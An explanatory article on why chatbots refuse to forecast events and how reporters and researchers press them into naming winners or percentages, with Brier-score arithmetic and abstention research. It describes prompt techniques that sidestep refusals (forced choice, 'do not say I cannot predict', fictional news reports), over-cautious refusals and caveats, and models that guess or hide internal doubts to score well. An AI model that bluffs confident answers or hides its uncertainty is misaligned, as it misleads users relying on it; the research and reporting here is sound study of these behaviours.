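# Pressing a chatbot for a forecast it first refuses to give, and how far to trust the answer

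## What a forecast is, and why chatbots decline to give one

People ask chatbots who will win an election, whether a share price will fall, or whether an illness will come back, and often the chatbot gives no forecast. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A user admits to having cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. The reply that OpenAI marks as correct says that forgiveness is personal, "so I can't predict how she'll respond", and offers general advice on rebuilding trust. OpenAI marks as wrong a reply that is sure she will forgive anyone who is truly sorry, because that reply is a white lie.

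Neither reply is much use as a forecast. A friend of the couple might have answered "probably not, maybe one chance in four", but OpenAI gives no example of that kind here. A refusal to predict is any reply without a usable forecast: an outright no, a disclaimer alone, or several outcomes with no choice among them. Journalists and researchers have ways of pressing a chatbot past such a reply, but they disagree about how to treat the definite answer they sometimes get. Some think the pressing produced it, and a few test sets even class questions about the future as unanswerable. Others think it is a forecast that the refusal had hidden, and still others would look only at how often such answers come true.

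### Naming a winner and giving a probability

A forecast can name a winner or give a probability. Newspapers like to name a winner because readers can check the forecast on election night. A probability gives more information. Two forecasters who put Candidate A's chances at 51% and 95% would name the same winner, but they should place very different bets. A single election can't settle whether a probability was right, though, since a candidate with a 70% chance of winning still loses three times in ten.

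Checking a forecaster's percentages takes many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happened, and the percentages match as closely for events they put at 20% or 90%. This alone takes little knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a blog column on forecasting, describes a way to do it: if 16% of a forecasting site's past politics questions resolved yes, a forecaster can answer 16% to every new politics question, whatever it is about.

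The Brier score penalises uninformative forecasts as well as badly calibrated ones. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The three invented questions below are scored once for a forecaster who gives percentages and once for the same forecaster when required to answer only yes or no.

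| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Flat answer | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the mayor keep her seat? | 80% | Yes (1) | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | Yes | 0 |
| Will the central bank cut rates in June? | 60% | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | Yes | 1 |
| Will the strike last past Friday? | 10% | No (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | No | 0 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.137 | | 0.333 |

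The flat answers are right two times out of three, yet they score worse than answering 50% to everything. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when the forecaster states *p* itself. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters do best, on average, by stating the chance they believe. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average, stating 50% scores 0.25, and stating 100% scores 0.30. Demanding one name and no hedging amounts to demanding a forecast of 100%, which scores worse on average than 50% whenever the favourite's true chance is below 75%.

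A Brier score also means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten cites two comparisons for Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. On questions about AI, its forecasters scored 0.160, where a low-information guess of the 16% kind would have scored 0.248. On 64 questions that Metaculus shared with a rival site, Manifold, they scored 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107. Scores are comparable only within one set of questions, so the 0.160 and 0.084 don't show that Metaculus forecasts other subjects twice as well as it forecasts AI.

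### How a chat model comes to answer

A chatbot starts as a base model, which its developer trains on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. By predicting one token after another, the model can continue any passage. A base model given the first lines of a news report dated the morning after an election will write the rest, including who won. It has no particular tendency to refuse a question or to answer it, and may follow the question with three more, as a quiz sheet would.

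Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on conversations with examples of good replies, then rewards the replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer. OpenAI says its own models can continue any text, but that it has tuned them on conversations in which they play a single role, the assistant. Familiar chatbot phrases, including those about being unable to predict the future, belong largely to that role.

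Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Unless the chatbot can search the web, it lacks information about later events and may guess at them. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a software vendor asked 23 models a question about the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, began its reasoning by assuming that Democrats had held the presidency after the 2024 election, which Donald Trump had won, and so it treated Republicans as the opposition party. Since the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, this mistake applies the historical pattern to the wrong party.

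Most people question a model through an app, such as ChatGPT on a phone. Programmers and researchers mostly use the API, an interface through which their own software sends text to the model and gets text back. In the app, the company adds a system message (standing instructions the user doesn't see), notes from the user's earlier conversations, and web search. With the API, the developer writes most of the instructions, although OpenAI warns that it may insert system messages there too, and that developers may not know what is in them.

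Two people can question "the same model" and get different behaviour, and the app can change from one use to the next. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 describe a system prompt update that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a friendlier default personality. That month OpenAI also shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered. It shortened the longest setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February. The models' names in the app stayed the same throughout. In February OpenAI also removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged, so researchers could still test a chatbot that the public could no longer open in the app.

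### Four causes of a refusal

Some refusals come from missing information. The model's training text may end before the campaign began, the app may have no search, or the answer may depend on a private fact such as a girlfriend's temper. A reader can often fix this by supplying the facts. But missing information is a weaker reason to refuse than it seems, because a forecaster never has all of it. Someone who knows only how often sitting mayors win re-election can still give a percentage.

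Caution from post-training is harder to see, and here the Model Spec is informative because OpenAI trains its models towards it. The company lists predictions of future states among the causes of uncertainty and describes their outcomes as inherently uncertain. It then ranks the possible replies. A confident right answer comes top, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. For a fact about the past, a grader can look up which of these a reply was. For a forecast nobody can, until the event. Whether silence is then the safer choice depends on how heavily the training punishes errors, and a ranking doesn't settle that. Suppose a right hedged answer earns one point and silence earns none. If a wrong hedged answer loses one point, the model does best to answer whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three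 points, it should answer only above 75%, and in a close election it would always stay silent. (The points are invented; OpenAI publishes only the order.)

OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't require a chatbot to withhold a forecast. By default, OpenAI wants uncertainty expressed in everyday words, such as "I think" or "it might be", and percentages only when a user or developer asks for them. This rule is a guideline, the Spec's lowest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can implicitly override it. In a neighbouring example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and OpenAI marks as a violation the reply that it is hard to say and all just speculation. On that reading, a chatbot that answers an election question with only a disclaimer falls short of the Spec, and a user who asks for a percentage is using an option the Spec provides.

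In another of OpenAI's examples, however, a user insists that the chatbot pick a side in an unnamed debate, saying they will be punished otherwise. In the approved reply, the chatbot says it is flipping an imaginary coin and answers yes. The debate is a matter of opinion, not a forecast, but a definite answer chosen this way contains no information.

These rules were in the October 2025 edition, and OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its released models didn't yet fully follow them. OpenAI says the edition of 18 August 2026 has a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions that rest on false premises. The company also changes how cautious its models are from one to the next. In March 2026, for example, it advertised an update of GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats.

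Company policy is a separate cause that applies to particular subjects. For money and health, the Spec's general principle is that the chatbot should express more doubt where an error could cause serious financial loss or physical harm. For elections, the companies publish special statements. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press once polls close. OpenAI also bans political advertising on its platform and mass-produced campaign messages, and commits to politically neutral answers. The statement sets no rule on predicting who will win.

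*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the three companies' public statements. Anthropic shows banners that link to Democracy Works' voting resources, forbids various forms of election abuse, and trains and tests its Claude models for even-handed treatment of political views. Google relies on links to official sources, watermarks in AI-generated media and its existing rules against deception. These measures deal with voting procedure, fakes, abuse and bias, and none of them bans forecasts, though a company may give its models instructions that it doesn't publish. A model trained hard for neutrality might also treat "the Republican will probably win" as taking sides, even though it is a claim about votes that a Democrat could make just as well. OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a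 kind of agenda.

The remaining cause is an instruction added by the app. A bank that builds a help desk on somebody else's model can instruct the model never to comment on markets, and the customer sees only the refusal. The maker of the model can do the same in its own product. Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms* reports a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine, none of which would forecast a winner. The models in Opper's poll did pick an outcome for the midterms. Hidden instructions might explain the difference, since Evertune tested consumer products. But Opper also gave its models a fixed list of outcomes to choose from, and the two vendors tested different sets of models, so these results don't show which of these factors mattered.

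A user can separate the possible causes of a refusal by changing one thing at a time. If the refusal disappears when the user pastes in recent polls, the chatbot lacked information. If it disappears when the user sends the same words to the same model through the API, the app was probably responsible. If the chatbot forecasts a football match but refuses to forecast a Senate race with equally good data, the subject caused the refusal, which suggests policy or training for neutrality. A refusal that none of these explains looks like general caution.

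### Forecasting a winner and recommending a candidate

Chatbots' election rules mostly concern recommendations ("whom should I vote for?") rather than forecasts ("who will win?"). The vote count shows whether a forecast was right, but it can't refute a recommendation, which depends on what the voter wants.

In practice, advice can contain a forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic advice on an open mayoral primary, where she wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Such advice makes sense only with some view of who is likely to finish where, so it relied on an implicit forecast that nobody had asked for and nobody could score. Pratt lost and both Bass and Raman went through, but that doesn't show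 whether a vote for Bass was the better choice.

The best evidence on how chatbots' reluctance to answer election questions changes over time also concerns recommendations. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT before and after the November 2026 midterms. It recruited people in five states with close Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine), 160 before the vote and 167 about a week after. A browser extension sent the same set of political questions through each participant's own ChatGPT account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. The questions included requests for voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

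Before the election, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers to such requests. Afterwards it did so in 34 of 616, or 5.5%. In one of these, on corporate corruption, it told a Texan that the Democrat James Talarico had been the closest match. Memory made no difference, as 17 of the 34 answers came with memory and 17 without it.

A chatbot's reluctance can therefore vary with the date, and it may also vary with the wording of the question. After the vote, the researchers had to put the question in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), and they say they cannot tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the date or to the wording. Something in the app had certainly changed, since 78% of the voting-advice answers cited Democracy Works before the election and none did after. But the researchers can't show that this change made ChatGPT more willing to give advice. The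 shift was also modest in absolute terms, as ChatGPT still named nobody in more than nine answers out of ten.

None of these 34 answers was a forecast, because the races were already over. The audit bears on forecasts only by analogy. If a chatbot's restraint on one kind of election question can weaken within weeks, its refusal to predict on a given day is poor evidence that it is permanently unable to.

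### Refusing, or answering with low confidence

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can decline to answer, or it can answer and give a low probability of being right. Its choice seems to depend partly on which company made it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) put 200 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models through the companies' APIs, three times each. The model had to return a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 that the letter was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and matters the authors call unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

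OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models sometimes gave no usable letter. This happened in 18.7% of answers from GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model, and in just under 4% of answers from the standard GPT-5. Anthropic's models and Google's later Gemini 3.x models almost never refused, and instead picked a letter and stated low confidence.

These results don't show which companies' chatbots tend to decline to forecast. Most of the refusals came on the word-recall questions, and in most of those the model declined on copyright grounds to reproduce text from a book. The kiosk questions come closest to forecasting, but even they concern facts that someone could have checked. The results also don't describe what ChatGPT app users encountered by the summer of 2026, because OpenAI had retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT that February.

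When a model refuses to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues score it as if it had picked a letter at random with 25% confidence, the calibrated figure for a blind guess among four options. Such a guess is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is 0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875. They argue that leaving refusals out would favor the models that refuse most on hard questions.

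Readiness to answer did not predict accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave a usable answer every time and shared the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave a usable answer every time but scored 0.367, roughly twice as bad as guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. The probabilities it gave were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers it gave high probabilities were often wrong. GPT-5 Nano, despite its many refusals, scored 0.133.

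## How journalists and researchers get a definite answer

A questioner can press a chatbot for a forecast by giving it permission to guess, dictating the form of the answer, supplying information, or replacing the forecasting task with a different one. Researchers often combine several of these methods in a single prompt. The result is a name, a stated probability (the percentage the model writes), or a sampled frequency (the share of separate runs in which the model names a given outcome).

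Suppose four novelists, Adler, Bose, Costa and Dunne, are on the shortlist for the Harbour Prize, and the jury will announce the winner on 12 November. In October a reader asks a chatbot who will win. It declines to pick one, saying that all four are strong contenders and that juries are hard to predict. The table shows what the reader could try next and how the chatbot might reply to each attempt.

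| Method | Wording | Possible reply | What it changes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the demand | "Who will win the Harbour Prize?" once more | "Probably Bose." | Nothing in a new chat; permission in the same one | Name |
| Forced choice | "Name one winner. Do not hedge." | "Bose." | Permission and form | Name |
| Best guess or bet | "If you had to bet, whom would you back?" | "I'd back Bose." | Permission | Name |
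| Forecaster's role | "You are an expert forecaster of literary prizes." | "Bose is the favourite, at about 40%." | Permission | Name or stated probability |
| Fixed format | "Give each author's chance as 'Forecast: X%'." | Adler 25%, Bose 40%, Costa 20%, Dunne 15% | Form | Stated probabilities |
| Running and counting | The forced choice, in 20 separate chats | Bose 17 times, Adler 3 times | Form | Sampled frequency: Bose 85% |
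| Evidence or web search | The original question, with bookmakers' odds | "Adler is the favourite." | Information | Whatever the question asks for |
| Narrative prompt | "Write a news report dated 13 November about the winner." | "Costa took the Harbour Prize last night..." | Task | Name, inside a story |
| Named outcome | "Will Bose win?" | "Probably not." | Task | Yes or no, or a stated probability |

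Most of these replies could come from a single opinion. A model that gives Bose a 40% chance will name Bose in a forced choice, but answer "probably not" when asked whether Bose will win. Over 20 forced choices it may name Bose 17 times, which looks like 85% confidence. Three newspapers could use the same model on the same day and report that AI picks Bose, that AI expects Bose to lose, and that AI is nearly certain Bose will win.

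### Permission to guess

The simplest method is to ask again. A chatbot usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same question in a new chat can get a different reply. UA.News' *Google AI Mode avoided 2020 election answer in US* describes how the technology site Ars Technica tested AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine. AI Mode sometimes declined to name the winner of the 2020 presidential election and pointed to official records instead. In several cases, it named the winner when the testers resubmitted the same query. The test shows only that refusals can vary by chance, since it covered a past event and not a forecast.

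A questioner can often get an answer by repeating the request. If a chatbot refuses four times in five, there is about a 67% chance of at least one answer in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). If an article prints only the successful try, readers don't see the refusals that came before it. *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here's What They Said*, from Rational Ground, a site that publishes election forecasts, describes a stricter practice of counting every refusal and never asking again to get a better answer.

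Insisting within the same chat is different because the refusal and the user's complaint are now part of the model's input. The complaint makes clear that a guess is welcome, but it also pressures the model to give one, whether or not it has any basis for choosing an answer.

Journalists and researchers can press for a forecast in their first message by making the model choose between fixed answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains and tests AI agents on questions about real events. Its template for yes-or-no questions tells the model not to refuse, adds "Do not say 'I cannot predict the future'", and requires the reply to end with A or B in a box. This rules out disclaimers and lists of possibilities, but it also removes any sign of how sure the model is, so a boxed A may be no more than a random guess.

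Researchers who run a model on their own machines can force the choice more tightly by writing the beginning of its reply themselves, so that the next words have to be the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used this method on a forecasting model called EF-32B before it had reasoned about the question. On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched the one EF-32B gave most often when it could reason first. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning first led to the correct answer 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

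Asking for a best guess is gentler, because it shows that the user will accept an answer that may turn out wrong. "Bet" is less exact than it seems, because the best bet depends on the bookmaker's odds as well as the chance of winning. Say Bose has a 40% chance and a bookmaker offers even money. A winning £1 bet returns £2, so the average return is 80p. If Dunne has a 15% chance at ten to one, a winning £1 bet returns £11, and the average return is £1.65. A chatbot that recommends a bet on Dunne may still give Bose the higher chance of winning.

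Users can assign the model a role by asking it to answer as a professional forecaster instead of a cautious assistant. The template in *FutureWorld* opens by calling the model "an agent that can predict future events". The role adds no facts about the event and doesn't specify the form of the answer, so the template also needs its instruction about boxes.

### Percentages and counts

Requiring a specific answer format can get a probability from a model that would otherwise only discuss considerations. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compares different wordings of such a request. Its basic prompt asks for an estimate between 0% and 100%, written as "Forecast: X%". Some variants add worked examples of other forecasts, and another tells the model that getting the forecast right is extremely important to the user "personally and professionally". All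 of them ask for a number in a set format, with no obvious place for a disclaimer.

A model can still avoid making a forecast by answering 50%, or 25% for each of four novelists. A reader can't always tell such an answer from a real judgement that the contenders have equal chances. If a journalist asks about each novelist in a separate chat, the four percentages may also not add up to 100. For example, if the model gives each novelist a 40% chance, the total is 160%, and at least some of the numbers must be wrong. Asking for all four percentages at once, and telling the model that they must add up to 100%, avoids this.

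Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly and counting its answers gives a percentage even when each reply is just a name. Before the American football championship in February 2026, the sports site RotoWire had ChatGPT simulate the game ten times, with a score and a winner each time. RotoWire's *Super Bowl 60* (2026) explains that this let the site compare how often each team won and by how much. With only ten runs, the percentage is imprecise. If one team won seven of them, a 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run rate would run from about 40% to 89%.

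More runs narrow that interval, but they only measure more precisely how often the model gives each answer. If a model puts Bose's chance at 40%, higher than anyone else's, and always names the likeliest winner, it will name Bose in all of a thousand runs, even though by that estimate Bose will probably lose. Simulated games have a related weakness, because a chatbot that "simulates" a match by writing down a plausible score has no mechanism that makes upsets occur as often as they do in real matches.

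Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can skip most of the work of counting repeated answers. These are the probabilities the model computes for each candidate word before picking one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that the probabilities EF-32B computed for its forced answers had a correlation of 0.982 with the frequencies from repeated forced answers. The probabilities also revealed plausible answers that had never appeared in 50 ordinary runs. Users of a chatbot app can't see these numbers.

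### Supplying evidence

Pasting in facts or switching on web search deals with refusals caused by a lack of information. Questioners usually combine this with one of the other methods, because it doesn't change the task or specify the form of the answer. For the 2026 men's football World Cup, researchers at LMU, the university in Munich, built a site that scores language models' predictions of matches and of the tournament. The models include GPT, Claude and Mistral, according to LMU's *FIFA World Cup* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI replaces Paul the Octopus for 2026 World Cup tips* (2026) reports that the researchers test forecasts based on the models' internal knowledge and others that draw on online information about injuries, squads and betting markets. Comparing the two lets the researchers see how much the extra information helps.

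Betting odds are useful evidence, but they are other people's forecasts. Desmarais (2025), in *Who will be the next pope?*, put that question to five chatbots for Euronews before the conclave of May 2025. Grok-2 gave Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle of the Philippines a 22% chance and cited the betting platform Polymarket. The 22% may be a good estimate, but it reflects the views of Polymarket's bettors, and readers learn very little from it about Grok-2.

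Researchers who test a model on past events face another difficulty if it can search the web, because it may find the result. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) prints two sets of standing instructions for a model with search tools. The first says that the event has happened or is under way and tells the model to look it up. The second says that the date is a cutoff chosen by the researchers, that the event "has not yet occurred", and that no correct answer exists online. The second set turns the search task into a forecasting task, but it doesn't remove any web pages. If the event is in fact over, researchers also have to block or filter anything published after the cutoff.

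### Changing the question

A narrative prompt asks for fiction. Rational Ground has Claude and ChatGPT write a scene from a television drama in which a news anchor, Dana Whitfield, announces a projected Senate winner. The site then turns each candidate's share of wins across the scenes into a percentage. *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*, an article in the Polish weekly Polityka, reports that researchers have also used a shorter version. Models usually refused to forecast the 2024 presidential election directly, so the researchers asked them to imagine that the vote was over and answer a series of related questions.

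Asking for a news report dated the morning after the event can work because hedging would look odd in one. But the model is then writing a story, and an outsider's victory may make a better story than the favourite's. If it writes "Costa took the Harbour Prize last night", it has not claimed that Costa is likely to win. The method also doesn't always get an answer, and Claude declined to write some of Rational Ground's scenes.

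Naming the outcome is a smaller change than asking for a story. If the question is "Will Bose win?" instead of "Who will win?", the model can judge a given candidate without having to come up with one. The name is also a hint, because people rarely ask about a candidate with no chance. An open question can avoid the hint and still be precise enough to score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes rules for writing such questions, which must state the date, the source that will settle the matter and the exact form of the answer, without revealing anything about the answer. For the invented prize, the question might be "Which author will the Harbour Prize's website list as this year's winner by 30 November? Give a surname."

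The best evidence that this change can remove refusals comes from questions about the past. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Google about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The Google models' training text ran to January 2025 and the OpenAI models' to August 2025, so none of the answers was a forecast. For each fact, the researchers asked one open question, such as the final score of a game, and also asked the model to judge two proposed answers, one correct and one altered.

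OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some of the open questions, more often on subjects where they were likely to be wrong. Google's two smaller models never refused. When the researchers supplied an answer and asked whether it was right, none of the six models refused.

That willingness was weak evidence of what a model knew. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, got essentially none of the open questions right and sensibly refused many of them. It then judged every proposed answer and was right 39% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did gain from the change, getting 45% of the open questions right and 73% of the judgements. But these percentages aren't directly comparable, because a blind guess at a basketball score is almost never right, while a blind yes or no is right half the time.

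The judgements also leaned towards yes. GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of the correct answers but rejected only 64% of the false ones. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't recall a set of lottery numbers and treated the question itself as evidence, reasoning that statements in prompts of this kind are often accurate. If forecasts work the same way, a reader who asks "Will Bose win?" will get a more favourable view of Bose than one who asks who will win. Davidson and colleagues did not test that, and forecasts might differ because the Harbour Prize has no result before 12 November for a model to recognise, while the score of a past game may be in its training data.

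### The next pope

In several published cases, a reporter pressed a reluctant chatbot for a forecast of the 2025 conclave. Desmarais questioned five chatbots, and two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, gave no forecast at first because they treated Pope Francis as still in office. Their training text ended in 2024, and he died in April 2025. Desmarais supplied the missing evidence by correcting them.

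DeepSeek treated the correction as a hypothetical scenario and wrote that the choice would depend on what the cardinals were looking for. It suggested Tagle and two African cardinals if they wanted to recognise the Church's growth in the global South, and other names if they wanted a European reformer or a conservative, but it didn't predict which they would choose. Claude accepted that the office was vacant and explained how a conclave works, but it also gave no forecast, saying the result "would depend on the deliberations of the College of Cardinals". So either missing information was not the only cause of the refusal, or news of the death alone was too little to base a forecast on.

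In The Global Filipino Magazine's *Could AI predict the next leader of the Catholic Church?*, the chatbot first listed several candidates. The magazine then wrote, "Choose only one and tell me why he's the right one," and the chatbot chose Tagle. This prompt forces a choice without suggesting a name, but "the right one" could mean the man most likely to win or the man who ought to. The chatbot's reasons began with Tagle's closeness to Francis and their shared emphasis on mercy and the poor, which would suit either reading.

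AFP's *Asked to predict the next pope, AI bots hedge bets* (2025) shows two chatbots responding differently. Mistral's chatbot replied that it could not "predict or speculate", and AFP reports no attempt to press it. ChatGPT wrote "If I had to make a prediction" and named Tagle, then added that this was "not a prediction in the crystal ball sense". AFP doesn't print its questions, so readers can't tell whether ChatGPT introduced the "if" or repeated it from the reporter's question.

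Reardon (2025) reports in *AI predicted the next pope. Did it get it right?* that the cardinals elected Robert Prevost. Desmarais does not list him among any chatbot's candidates. ChatGPT had given Tagle only about a 35% chance, so his loss is weak evidence against its forecast. The omission of Prevost is stronger evidence against the chatbots, but without a full set of percentages we can't tell how small a chance they gave him.

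The reporting makes these cases hard to check. AFP gives no model versions. Desmarais says she asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet but later attributes the refusal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. She doesn't give the exact wording of her question or the correction, the number of attempts, or a full transcript. If she had asked DeepSeek ten times, it might have named one man in some of its answers.

Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, describe a different kind of test in much more detail. They tested whether chatbots would send a Texan to sites that take bets on elections, and the chatbots did so in 48 of 50 runs. They print their questions word for word and name the five models. They used free accounts with memory off, cleared the browser's stored data before each conversation, and spread the runs over several days. A newspaper could do most of this in an afternoon with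 a question about who will become pope or win a prize.

### The World Cup and the end of the world

During the 2026 World Cup, the Indian broadcaster NDTV pressed chatbots for a forecast before they could refuse, by adding two words to its question. NDTV's *Who Will Win FIFA World Cup 2026?* (2026) gives the prompt as "Who will win FIFA World Cup 2026? (maximum probability)". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all named Spain. The added words make the question easier because the model only has to name the favourite, not claim that it will win. ChatGPT answered in those terms, calling Spain the "consensus favourite".

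If each chatbot was repeating the same consensus, the four matching answers for Spain amount to one forecast. The Straits Times reports that Mistral's chatbot picked France, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen picked Argentina. The article doesn't give the questions, so the differences could come from the models or from the way people asked.

Nautilus' *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse* gives an example of directional pressing, which hints at the wanted answer. In September 2026, a user of the social network X asked Grok whether AIs were going to kill everyone, and Grok answered "No." The user then told it to play devil's advocate against its own answer and be "super harsh", and Grok wrote that AIs would wipe humanity out deliberately. When the user asked for a harsher answer, Grok described incinerating cities. Its answers changed because the user had stopped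 asking what would happen and told it to argue for one side.

The Nautilus writer then asked Claude whether AI would really kill all humans in ten years. Claude declined to predict, replying that "no one knows", and described the range of expert opinion. The writer didn't press for a percentage and moved on to how engineers might make AI safe. Nautilus doesn't give either chatbot's version or say whether the writer asked more than once.

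A few weeks later, in Gulf News' *We asked Claude if Anthropic's AI could be a 'catastrophic risk'*, Claude answered a similar question with "yes, in principle". The question had changed from whether AI will cause a catastrophe to whether it could, which is why the answer sounds more definite than "no one knows". As Gulf News points out, Claude was allowing that the danger could exist, without predicting it. Someone could give that answer whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two.

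## The view that the refusal is the right answer

People who defend the refusal argue that the model lacks the information to make the forecast, and that pressing it doesn't supply any. The model still has to write something, so it guesses, and readers mistake the guess for a forecast based on good evidence because the two look the same on the page.

In a small test using a past fact, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single confident date. The model guessed even though the prompt allowed it not to answer, and a forced choice removes that option.

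Some evidence suggests that readers trust such answers too much, though little of it concerns forecasts. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Jeremiah Hain, a Los Angeles psychotherapist who used ChatGPT to help him choose candidates for mayor and other offices. "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess," he said, and posted a video urging other voters to do the same. This is a single case, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those wanted help deciding how to vote.

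Readers also cannot rely on an answer's appearance. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a test by Forum AI, a company run by a former head of news partnerships at Meta. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. A diligent reader could have caught those errors because they were about the news, but could not catch a wrong forecast the same way.

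### "Unanswerable" questions and the reward for guessing

Researchers who study abstention, or declining to answer directly, have built this view into their test sets. For *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues paid online workers to write 3,437 questions that have no definite answer. They classed 659 of these (19%) as "Future Unknown", meaning questions about the future "we cannot know". Their example is which stock will perform best over the next ten years. Other classes include unsolved scientific problems and questions too vague to answer, such as the exact weight of a watermelon.

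Amayuelas and colleagues' software grades a reply by comparing it with a list of phrases that express uncertainty. A reply that begins "It is difficult to predict the future" counts as correct, so a model can get full marks with a disclaimer alone. A reply that names a stock and gives it a 2% chance would probably fail unless it also used one of the phrases.

They then trained several of Meta's Llama 2 models on such questions. One of the chat models improved from 0.545 to 0.788 on the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct (the maximum is 1). GPT-4 scored 0.762. The plain models needed only about 256 examples to improve and the chat models about 512, though the training made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse. A model that learns to hedge from a few hundred examples may have learned to add a disclaimer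 to questions about the future without learning which of them it could answer well.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including Amayuelas and colleagues' questions about the future. It classes those questions as "Answer Unknown", meaning they have no documented, commonly agreed answer, and counts abstaining as the correct response. This was the one kind of unanswerable question that the models handled well. On one set that includes future events, they abstained almost every time they should have. They were bad at noticing missing information, and some almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

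The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, especially because developers now train most leading models to reason at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two early reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. One of them, s1.1, answered 80% of the answerable questions correctly, against 75% for its predecessor, Qwen 2.5, but abstained on only 43% of the unanswerable ones, against Qwen's 71%. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, so a reader who sees only a boxed A or B may miss them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in reasoning models that internally register that a problem has no solution and then answer it anyway.

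Kalai and colleagues think models guess because of the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose Model A always admits when it is unsure, and Model B is identical but guesses instead. Model B will score higher, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model like it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in exams. They want the main tests to stop penalising models for saying "I don't know", because they think a few extra tests for made-up answers won't outweigh all the others.

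This explains why a definite answer is poor evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model should refuse to forecast. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Lottery numbers have no learnable pattern either, but elections do. Sitting mayors usually win, and presidents' parties usually lose seats at midterms.

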